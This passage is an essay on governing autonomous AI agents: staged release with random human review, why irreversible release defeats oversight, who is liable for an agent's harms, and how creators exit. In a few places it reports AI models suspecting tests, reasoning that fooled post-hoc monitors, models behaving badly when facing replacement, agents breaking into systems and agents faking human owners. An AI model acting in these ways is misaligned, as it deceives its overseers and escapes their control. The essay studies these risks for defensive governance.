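Supporters of staged release can accept nearly all of this and reply that they never meant to rely on a single test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* takes this view. It notes that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. It argues that tests before deployment remain necessary but that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization.

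Suppose the library lets the bulletin agent answer subscribers' emails without approval. It may send ten replies a day, and a librarian later reads two of them, chosen at random. If a fault spoils one reply in 20, the librarian has about a 95% chance of seeing a bad reply within a month, and could then restore the approval step. The agent would send about 15 bad replies in that month.

This gives the library evidence it couldn't get from a simulated test. The subscribers and their questions are real, so the agent has no simulation to recognize. It also can't tell which replies the librarian will read, so it can't behave well only for those. Because the library changed one power at a time, a new kind of error probably comes from the latest change.

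The method depends on a reviewer who can recognize bad conduct. Anthropic found that monitors reading a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident it assessed in September, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody had been harmed. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour. For the same reason, a librarian should read what the agent sent before reading its explanation.

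Good conduct at one step is also weaker evidence about the next if the stakes rise sharply. An agent that answers emails honestly has shown little about how it would handle $20,000. The library could let it spend $10 a month, then $50, and check the accounts each time. That would expose most careless agents while putting little money at risk. An agent that was waiting for a larger sum before misbehaving would still pass, but it could do little harm while it waited, and the library could take the money back.

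### The step that nobody can undo

Small steps are safe because people can act on what they learn from each one. If nobody can stop the agent, a librarian who finds a bad reply cannot prevent the next one. The damage is then no longer limited to the 15 bad replies, because the fault may continue for years or a worse one may appear.

The evidence from earlier steps also doesn't cover permanent release. Somebody could have taken back control on every day in the record, so for days when nobody can, n is zero and the 3/n formula gives no bound. Osogami's rule doesn't help either, because a permanently released agent may take an unlimited number of actions without human involvement, and no safe sequence of a fixed length is a precedent for that.

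A creator could rehearse the final release of control with a temporary lockout like TEE_HEE's, which returned its account after seven days. But ten week-long lockouts without misconduct would still leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance of misconduct per week. An agent that knew when the lockout would end, and whose plans took longer than a week, would also have a reason to wait for permanent release.

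A creator would need to know why the agent had behaved well to justify releasing it irreversibly. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity, might eventually reveal this, but for now it gives only hints. When Anthropic applied it to the Mythos 5 incident, the results weakly suggested that some of the model's statements didn't match its internal state.

The bulletin's release plan doesn't depend on such knowledge, because its last step gives the off-switch to the library. A few dozen good drafts and a librarian who has practised stopping the agent are reasonable grounds for handing over the switch, since a mistake would probably lead to some bad issues and an apology to subscribers, but they would not be grounds for removing it.

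## Who answers for harm an agent does

An apology to subscribers won't always be enough. Suppose the bulletin agent mistakes a researcher, Ortiz, for another with the same surname, and reports that Ortiz withdrew a seagrass study because the data were invented. Ortiz emails a complaint, but nobody reads it, and the agent repeats the claim in its next two issues. A funder then cancels Ortiz's $30,000 grant. The agent has $10 left over each month, so it would need 250 years to cover the loss, which Ortiz will bear unless somebody else pays.

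### The candidates

Suppose first that the biologist runs the agent on a rented server.

| Candidate | Part in the harm | Power to stop the third issue | Gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biologist, as creator and operator | Let the agent publish without anyone reading the drafts | Could have stopped it within a minute | The $10 monthly surplus and some reputation |
| The model's developer | Supplied the model that confused the names | Could have closed the account, but didn't know about the claim | $25 a month in fees |
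| The host | Ran the program | Could have suspended the server, but didn't know either | $5 a month in fees |
| A user, here a subscriber who had asked for news of withdrawn studies | Prompted the agent to cover the subject | None | The bulletin |
| The agent | Wrote and sent the claim | Could have read the complaint and held the issue back | Its running costs |

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes as a minimum standard that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. A human entity can be a person, a company or another legal body, but not an AI system alone. Direct harm excludes wider effects such as lost jobs, which the paper treats separately.

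Assigning responsibility for harm is meant to give somebody a reason to prevent it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the mistake.

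The principle would give Ortiz someone to pursue, but it doesn't determine who that is. Shavit and colleagues suggest agreeing on good practice for each role and then asking who departed from it. They don't firmly recommend a way to divide accountability, and they note that the division may depend on the setting. For example, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, and on the company when it sells the same agent as a consumer app.

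Other scholars would make the agent a legal person and require it to carry insurance. An insurer could pay Ortiz, but somebody has to buy the policy, and a higher premium gives only that buyer a reason to make the agent safer.

### Cause, control and profit

Causing harm is the most familiar ground for responsibility, but here it covers nearly everyone. Without the model, the server or the subscriber's request, the false claim would not have appeared. The law of negligence narrows the field by asking who failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

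B < P × L

Suppose one issue in 500 contains a false accusation that would cost its victim $30,000, so the expected loss is $60 an issue. If the biologist could catch every such accusation by spending $15 worth of time reading each draft, it would be careless not to. Even if reading caught only half of them, it would prevent $30 of expected loss for $15. The developer could also reduce the error rate, but probably not by checking facts about seagrass researchers.

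The power to stop an agent matters most once somebody knows about the harm. Shavit and colleagues argue that the organization that runs an agent and the operator of the data center could bear some of the responsibility for significant, continuing harm if they could have halted the agent. On the first Friday, the host had no reason to suspect anything. If the host had ignored a message from Ortiz on Monday, it would have a much weaker excuse for the third issue. A host that runs thousands of agents can't read all their output, and customers wouldn't want it to, so its duty should depend on what it knows or what a modest check would have revealed.

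Profit is a weaker ground for responsibility. There is a good argument that whoever takes the gains from a risky activity should bear its losses, and that party is also more likely to be able to pay. But the model's developer receives more money from the bulletin than anyone else, despite never having heard of it. If profit were the only test, the developer would owe Ortiz the largest share, and a creator who ran a reckless agent for fun would owe nothing. Profit is more useful for dividing the cost among parties who are already responsible. It also helps expose a creator who disclaims all control over an agent while collecting part of its income.

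### The same mistake under four arrangements

Suppose the agent makes the same mistake under one of three other arrangements. The coastal charity might buy a copy, run it on its own computer and use it to write to its own supporters. The biologist might transfer the agent to a foundation, as Andy Ayrey did with Truth Terminal's assets. Or the biologist might have destroyed the keys, with the agent now copying itself from host to host.

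| Arrangement | Whose choices led to the harm | Who could stop the third issue | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creator hosts the agent | The biologist's | The biologist, or the hosting company | The biologist, and the hosting company if it ignored a complaint |
| A customer hosts it | Mainly the charity's | The charity | The charity, and the biologist for any known fault that the sale concealed |
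| A foundation holds it | The foundation's, and the biologist's at the handover | The foundation | The foundation, and the biologist if the handover was careless |
| Nobody can stop it | The biologist's | No single party | The biologist |

When the charity hosts the agent, the charity decides whether anyone reads the drafts, and only the charity can stop them. The biologist's responsibility ended with the sale, unless the biologist knew that the agent confused people's names and didn't mention it. A contract can settle whether the charity may later recover money from the biologist, but it would not normally remove Ortiz's claim against either of them, because Ortiz never signed it.

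A foundation can give the victim a clear defendant that has too little money to pay. If the biologist gives it the agent and $2,000, Ortiz could win the case and still lose $28,000. The foundation formally satisfies the human-entity principle, but the biologist chose to put a risky activity into a body that couldn't pay for foreseeable accidents. A careful handover would include insurance or enough money to cover a plausible claim.

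When nobody can stop the agent, two of the three grounds for responsibility may apply to no one. No single party has the power to halt it, and nobody profits if it spends everything it earns on keeping itself running. The remaining ground is the biologist's decision to release it, which caused the situation and which the biologist could have refused to make.

### Giving away the off-switch

Someone who keeps an agent's off-switch can act on complaints about it, which is a reason to hold them responsible for harm it does. But if responsibility depended only on present control, creators would have an incentive to give up control to escape responsibility.

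Suppose the bulletin agent would do $2,000 of harm a year for ten years, and that $1,000 a year of checking would prevent three-quarters of it. A biologist who had to pay for the harm would buy the checks, because they would cut the annual cost from $2,000 to $1,500. If destroying the keys ended the biologist's liability, doing so would cut that cost to zero. The agent's victims would then bear at least $20,000 of losses, and probably more, since nobody could correct its faults.

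Shavit and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how far developers, operators and users will answer for harm an agent does after they lose control of it. They expect this to encourage better methods of control. The argument is stronger when people give up control deliberately, because they can't then use their lack of control as an excuse.

Holding the creator responsible after an irrevocable release could expose them to claims for decades over something they can no longer influence. That would be unfair after an ordinary handover. If the library takes the off-switch, trains a librarian to use it and knows about the agent's faults, it can prevent the next mistake, so responsibility should pass to the library. An irrevocable release has no recipient who can take on that duty, so the creator should remain responsible. A later event might still relieve the biologist of some responsibility,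 for example if a criminal rewrote the agent for a purpose nobody could have expected.

Foreseeability is harder to establish. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued in 2020 that negligence law fits AI poorly because liability depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, and people who use AI often can't foresee a particular error. The biologist could not have known that the agent would accuse Ortiz. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and anyone who has used a language model knows that it sometimes attaches a false claim to a real name. It is even easier to foresee that someone will eventually need to stop an agent that nobody can stop.

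### What the law says so far

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code. The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts reports that it took effect on January 1, 2026.

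The law leaves other defenses in place. The biologist could still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. Ortiz would still have to prove the rest of the claim, because the section removes one excuse and doesn't make developers or users pay for every harm. Its wording fits a creator who has released an agent, since a person who "developed" a system in 2026 will still have developed it in 2036. A company that only rents out servers could argue that it did none of the three things on the list. The ordinary rules of negligence would then apply, and the company would probably argue that it knew nothing.

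Singapore has issued guidance instead. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, states that the organizations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, calls the first version, released on January 22, 2026, a best-practice guide. Companies that follow the framework will find it easier to show that they took care, but it doesn't give a victim like Ortiz a new right to sue.

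IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends that contracts state what each supplier must do, and that a company reconsider using an agent if the contracts leave gaps. Inside the company, named people should be responsible for separate parts of the work. At the accounting firm PwC in Singapore, for example, the owner of a report-writing system answers for its responsible use, a technical team maintains and monitors it, and specialists check its drafts before anyone relies on them.

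IMDA also suggests watching for reviewers who approve nearly everything or approve very quickly. It suggests that the system refuse an agent's actions by default when the people who approve them can't be reached. That rule would have helped Ortiz, because the bulletin would have paused when the biologist stopped reading drafts.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the whole system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps. A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for breaking the other rules.

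Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, but it is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January.

The bill would cover a company only if the computing used to develop its system cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. It would also exempt organizations that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The biologist would have no duty under the bill, though the developer of the bulletin's model might. The bill's off-switch still wouldn't reach an agent that runs an open-weight model.

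The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It excludes events that happen during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the kill-switch power fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, replies in effect that there is no minimum now, since nothing requires developers to keep a working means of intervention. TechTarget reports that some customers have already begun asking AI suppliers for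 similar powers in their contracts.

A stop-power law also differs from a liability law in that the penalties would go to the government, so Ortiz would receive nothing. The law might still help later victims prove their cases, because a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and records of what the system did.

### Software that nobody can change

American courts have considered simpler software that nobody can stop, but no court ruling in these disputes concerns an AI agent of that kind. One example is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer". People deposit tokens in a shared pool and withdraw them to a different address, which hides where the money came from. The pools run on smart contracts that their makers put beyond anyone's control. More than 1,000 volunteers took part in removing that control, according to the court's account as reported by the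 law firm Morgan Lewis (2024).

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by a North Korean group. Six users sued. On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block "property". In *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain why the court thought the unalterable contracts were not property. The court reasoned that nobody can own them, because nobody can exclude anyone else from using them. They aren't contracts in the legal sense, because there is no second party to agree to them, and they aren't services, because they involve no human effort. The court also noted that the code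 kept running despite the sanctions, and that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

The decision was narrow. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) notes that the ruling binds only the courts of one region and left the sanctions on Tornado Cash's alterable contracts in place. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. The court also ruled only on what the government may block, not on who must pay for harm. Reed Smith, another law firm, concluded that prosecutors could still pursue the people involved.

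In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders of the crypto mixing service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to operate a money-transmitting business. The business moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). The jury reached no verdict on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. In August 2026, The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported that Storm was waiting for the judge to rule on his request for an acquittal, and that a retrial on the other charges was due to begin on April 26, 2027.

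Storm's conviction shows that a founder could not rely on the code being unalterable to avoid a trial. It is not a precedent for holding creators liable for whatever their released software does, because the charge was about running a business and the judge may yet overturn the verdict. Profit came up in both cases. The Fifth Circuit observed that Tornado Cash made no money from the contracts in dispute, while prosecutors claim that Storm did profit from the service, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*.

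The appeals ruling rewards people for giving up control. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the power to upgrade their contracts may expose those contracts to sanctions. It also describes legislation that requires some blockchain organizations to use amendable contracts. A developer who keeps control to comply with that legislation could therefore bring the contracts within reach of sanctions.

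It would be harder for an AI agent to benefit from the ruling, because its model can't practically run on a blockchain and needs a computer that someone owns. That computer is property, and a court can order its owner to switch it off.

### A company with nobody in it

A creator might instead try to place the agent inside a legal entity. In 2015 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already allow this through a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. A person forms an LLC with themselves as its only member. They adopt an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's output, transfer the program to the company, and then resign. The company then has no members, but the agreement still binds it to the program's output. The company could own property, sign contracts and be sued.

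Many states would dissolve an LLC that had gone 90 days without a member. Bayern thought that, under some statutes, the operating agreement could override this rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept the result. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, thought that LLCs without members were possible but saw this as a problem because they would suit criminals and leave nobody to punish.

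A company without members would also be hard to classify under the principle Shavit and colleagues propose, which counts a corporation as a human entity but not an AI system on its own. An LLC that only a program directs has the legal form of a company but is in substance an AI system on its own. Ortiz could sue it, but he could collect only what it owned, and no person connected with it would have a reason to prevent another false accusation.

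The arrangement would protect the biologist less than it seems to. Limited liability shields members from a company's debts, but it doesn't normally excuse their own carelessness. If it was careless to release the bulletin agent without a working off-switch, the biologist could still be liable for releasing it that way inside a company.

### When nobody knows who runs the agent

All of this assumes Ortiz can find the biologist. Suppose instead that the bulletin gives no name, its web address is registered anonymously, and somebody pays for the server in cryptocurrency. California's law would stop the operator from blaming the agent, but Ortiz would first have to identify an operator to sue.

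Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, like a business registration, that can be traced to the person it acts for. Agents could remain anonymous in many situations, because compulsory identification would make it easier to spy on people's use of AI. But a bank or a mailing service could demand the identifier before dealing with the agent. Criminals would have strong reasons to forge one. Shavit and colleagues also concede that identifiers may not help people who never dealt with the agent, such as Ortiz, who didn't subscribe to the bulletin and had no chance to ask who was behind it.

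Two members of Congress have proposed a first step, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which they announced on September 9 but had not formally introduced a week later (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The bill would ask the standards institute NIST for guidelines on how organizations should track agents and verify who built them. That could help companies that have lost track of their own agents, but an operator who wants to stay hidden would have little reason to follow the guidelines.

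In practice, Ortiz's best chance may be the mailing service or the host. Ortiz can identify either one from the emails or the web address. Either may know who pays the bill, and can stop the next issue even if it doesn't know who pays. It makes sense to expect a host to pass on a credible complaint and to suspend the agent if no one responds within a few days, since a host that did neither would be choosing to keep a harmful agent running.

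The same procedure could silence an honest bulletin. A dredging company that disliked the bulletin's coverage of seagrass might send the host repeated false complaints. The host should therefore let the operator reply, and should suspend the agent without deleting its files, so that the biologist can restart it if the complaints turn out to be false.

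## What a creator owes when it stops hosting an agent

If a host suspends the bulletin agent over a complaint, the biologist can reply and restart it. But a creator can go bankrupt, lose interest or die, and a developer can retire the model that an agent uses. Somebody then has to decide what happens to the agent, and the people who rely on it may not learn of the decision until the agent stops.

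### Who has a claim

What a creator owes users depends on how much they rely on the agent and what the creator led them to expect. Most of the bulletin's 400 subscribers could find seagrass papers elsewhere, so a few weeks' notice and a list of other sources would probably be enough. The coastal charity plans its fieldwork around the bulletin, so it needs more notice. Readers who paid in advance should get a refund for the issues they won't receive.

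A creator can also owe something to people who never used the agent. Suppose Ortiz finds the false accusation on the bulletin's website two years after the last issue. Somebody should still be able to correct it, so for as long as the old issues stay online, the biologist needs to provide a working address for complaints or let the university edit the site.

A creator owes the agent itself something only if the agent matters morally, and nobody has shown that any present agent does. If one did, the difference between pausing and deleting it would be very important, because a creator who can't afford to run an agent can often afford to store it.

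The reason for leaving affects how well anyone can meet these claims. A developer usually announces a model's retirement in advance. Bankruptcy leaves little money, but a judge can hear objections. Death may come without warning. A creator who has lost interest still has the time and money to leave properly, and so has the weakest excuse for failing to, but often nobody can require it.

### Five ways to leave

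| Exit | What users keep | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Closing down with notice | Time to find a replacement, and copies of their data | A useful agent ends although someone else might have run it |
| Selling it | The service, if the buyer continues it | The buyer gets private data and can change the agent |
| Giving it to users or a community | The service and some control over it | Nobody has the skill, money or duty to maintain it |
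| Archiving it | A chance that someone will revive it | The files leak, or nobody ever opens them |
| Leaving it to run | The service, until something breaks | Nobody corrects its mistakes or answers complaints |

Leaving the agent to run takes the creator the least effort, and users notice no difference at first. But it is the only one of the five options that leaves an active agent with nobody in charge. The other four work well together. The biologist could announce a closing date, offer the bulletin to the library in the meantime, and archive it if the library declines.

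### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or act as companions. Most only answer when someone writes to them, so they are not long-running agents in the full sense. But some users have talked to the same chatbots for years, and these users face the same problem as the bulletin's readers when the host runs out of money.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). The service stayed open while the company looked for a buyer. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the company said it intended to warn subscribers before changing paid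 features and that users could export their data or delete their accounts.

Users who export their conversations may still lose the character. Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* points out that users may not be able to load their conversations into another chatbot, and that a downloaded copy may not preserve how a character behaves.

After an auction on December 1, the company chose a buyer for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which, according to CNA, is backed by a venture fund called Octave. The buyer bid $24.7 million in cash, and other considerations brought the total to about $32 million. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), the buyer would get the brand, the website, the mobile apps, the AI models, and adult users' chat histories.

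Disney would pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the technology. It also agreed to hire at least 60 employees, most of the workforce, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. The new owner would therefore get the characters without most of the people who maintained them. Its cash bid equals only about three months of the company's recent losses, so the new owner would have to cut costs or increase revenue to keep the service open.

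Neither sale is final. A Delaware court is due to consider them on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31. Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, reported on December 3 that state attorneys general and a court-appointed privacy reviewer had asked for a seven-day delay of the hearing.

### What the attorneys general objected to

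The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale in November. The platform had more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had told characters posing as therapists and doctors about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out the coalition's main complaints about the proposed terms:

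- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data.
- The buyer could pass the data to another company without telling users, the states or the court.
- Bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court had not.
- The contract named no parent company or investors behind the buyer.

Delaware had registered the buyer only one day before Character.AI chose it to make the opening bid. Character.AI also asked the court to keep the buyer's financial sponsor confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal the sponsor's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The coalition wanted the judge to reject this bidder and, at a minimum, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. The judge still approved the bidder as lead bidder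 before the auction, according to KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* (2026).

The company later said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. That meets an important part of the objection, but the coalition also wanted to protect chats that adults had written as minors. The company's statement doesn't clearly cover what a 19-year-old wrote at 15, and it might also miss children who gave a false age when signing up.

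Character.AI had made conflicting statements about privacy. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data in a sale of its assets, while a notice on its website said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". One of its chatbots had also said that anything a user shared would stay between the two of them. The court therefore ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to review the sale and suggest safeguards. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the court gave the ombudsman the narrower task the company had proposed.

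Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* quotes the company's defense that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". The data moves with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. This is a serious argument, because a companion without its history would be much less valuable to its user. But it only supports moving the data of people who want to continue.

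Asking each user first would respect both groups. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, the ombudsman recommended getting customers' consent before their data passed to Barnes & Noble, which replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction". Users of a companion service have a stronger reason to agree than Borders' customers did, since agreeing would let them keep their characters. The company could delete the data of users who didn't answer after several reminders.

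A seller also has to put its promises into the contract. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that Character.AI's 48-page standard form for bidders included none of the nine user data conditions the states had requested. Alaska's acting attorney general warned that a buyer could reverse a safety measure, Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors' access, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*.

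Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wanted the court to stop the sale until it knew whether the company had any right to the data behind its models. But the company is losing over $8 million a month, so a long delay could end the service for everyone.

Notice also matters outside the United States. Infobae reports that 55% of the app's downloads come from developing economies. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change argues that Indian law should require companies to tell users before a transfer, so they have time to delete their data.

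According to ConductAtlas' *Popular Characters Retention After Account Deletion*, the company may keep a popular public character active after its maker deletes their account. This protects users if the maker loses interest, but it also means the maker can't withdraw the character by leaving.

### A robot that its owners could keep

The American company Embodied sold Moxie, a $799 robot companion for children aged five to ten, which relied on the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that an investment had fallen through and that the company was closing. Without the servers, the robot would lose most of its abilities, and parents had to explain to young children why it would soon stop talking.

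Embodied then offered an update that let the robots connect to OpenMoxie, free software that owners can run on a home computer. Families had to install the update before Embodied's servers closed, but after that they no longer needed the company. They also needed an account with OpenAI, whose models produce the robot's replies, and either the skill to run a small server or help from someone who had it.

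Releasing software in this way lets each family run its own copy, so no new owner receives every child's conversations. But nobody is obliged to fix security faults in OpenMoxie, and a parent who changes the instructions becomes responsible for what the robot says to a child. A creator planning this kind of exit should test the software with ordinary users while it can still pay staff to answer their questions.

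The bulletin agent would be easier to release because it is one small program that serves everyone, and a single capable subscriber could run it. The mailing list is more difficult, since the biologist shouldn't publish it with the code. Subscribers could instead sign up again with whoever takes over.

### When the developer retires the model

A creator can also lose access to an agent's model while still wanting to run the agent. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The biologist could use that time to run the old and new models on the same papers and correct any differences. An operator who wasn't reading the developer's emails might find out only when the agent's requests to the model failed.

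In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of those it used extensively inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and record any preferences it had about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers may want to study old ones. In tests, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement. Anthropic also thought that models might have morally relevant preferences, though it was uncertain.

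Anthropic first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were broadly neutral about being retired, and included requests for a standard process and for more support for users who had become attached to a model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published guidance for those users. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. Opus 3 had expressed an interest in sharing its writing, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for its essays.

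The interviews are weak evidence of what a model wants, because training shapes its answers and different wording might change them. Preserving the weights is a better precaution because it lets the creator revisit its decision later, even if the interviews are uninformative.

The commitments have two gaps for someone running an agent. First, Anthropic preserves the model but not the agent's notes, schedule and accounts, and preserving the model doesn't entitle the biologist to use it. Second, the promise lasts only as long as the company does. A developer in Character.AI's position would no longer be bound by such a promise when its models most needed protection. The models would then be protected only if someone outside the company also had a copy and the money to store it.

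### When the owner dies

If the biologist died, the bulletin agent would probably stop before long. The bank would cancel the card, the hosting company would eventually suspend the server, and subscribers would get no warning. But an agent that pays for its own computing from a cryptocurrency wallet, on a network that no single party controls, might keep running.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* explores that case through speculative design, a kind of fiction that uses realistic objects to provoke thought about a possible future. It centers on an imaginary technical standard, ERC-42424, dated February 20, 2035. The project's creators took turns designing rules and attacking them, with language models helping on both sides. The result is useful for finding weaknesses in a plan, but it is not evidence that agents will behave this way or that the rules would work.

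The paper gives three options for an agent whose owner has died. Someone can terminate it, though this may be impossible on a network designed to be unstoppable. Someone can emancipate it, letting it act without an owner, but then nobody is responsible for what it does. Or a person can inherit it. The imaginary standard uses inheritance and requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir.

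The owner can change the heir at any time. Once an official registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a collectively managed pool. The same rules apply if an owner loses the keys or an organization stops functioning.

The idea extends an existing draft standard, ERC-7878, which lets people leave digital tokens to an heir. Unlike tokens, an agent keeps spending money and making agreements while the heirs wait, so whoever inherits it may also inherit commitments it made after the owner died. The paper leaves open whether an heir may refuse an agent and what would happen to one that nobody accepts.

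That last problem is easy to solve for most present agents, because the host can switch them off. The biologist's family could close the bulletin, offer it to the library or keep it going. But if nobody can stop an agent, someone has to inherit it or it will have no owner, which is another reason not to build such an agent.

### The comparison with feral animals

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* calls an agent without an owner "feral", like the descendants of domesticated animals that live in the wild. Feral animals adapt to new conditions while keeping some of the abilities that people bred into them. They do harm because they are good at surviving. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 billion to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. Similarly, an agent could do harm by continuing to earn money efficiently after the reason for earning it had gone.

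The law treats animals differently according to who owns them. The owner of a domesticated animal is usually responsible for it, whereas a wild one belongs to nobody until someone captures it. The paper finds four possible policies for agents in the ways people deal with animals:

- Laws against abandonment would require each agent to keep a human owner.
- Rules on capture would give an ownerless agent to whoever regained control of it.
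- Controls like those on invasive species would get exchanges and payment companies to refuse it service.
- Legal protection, like that for wild mustangs in the United States, would preserve agents that people had come to value.

The comparison with cats fits few agents so far. A cat can feed itself and breed, but an agent needs somebody to sell it computing power and, usually, access to a model. The descendants of Spore.fun's original agent all died out. But running out of money may not end an agent on a blockchain, because anyone who later adds funds to its wallet can start it again. An agent can also be copied and moved far more easily than an animal.

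Animal abandonment laws are still a good model because they place the duty on owners while they have the animal. While it hosts the agent, a creator can name a successor and test the off-switch in an afternoon. It would be much harder to find an agent that no longer has an owner and persuade every company to stop dealing with it.

### False deaths and false owners

Any system that transfers property automatically when someone dies gives people a reason to cheat. In the paper's scenarios, a thief gets a living owner declared dead and takes over their agents. Someone who has a dead owner's keys hides the death and keeps collecting the income. In the worst case, a valuable inheritance gives somebody a motive to kill the owner.

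The creators respond by requiring several independent witnesses, a delay before the transfer, and a period in which the owner can object. Hu and Long's design for wills carried out by agents goes further by stopping the process at any verified sign of life from the owner. Each safeguard also adds an institution that people have to trust, which the builders of such networks wanted to avoid.

Proving that an owner is human raises a different problem. An agent might invent a person, using a false identity or paying people to pass checks on its behalf, and name that person as its owner or heir. The register would then list the agent as compliant, although no real person was in charge and the agent in effect owned itself.

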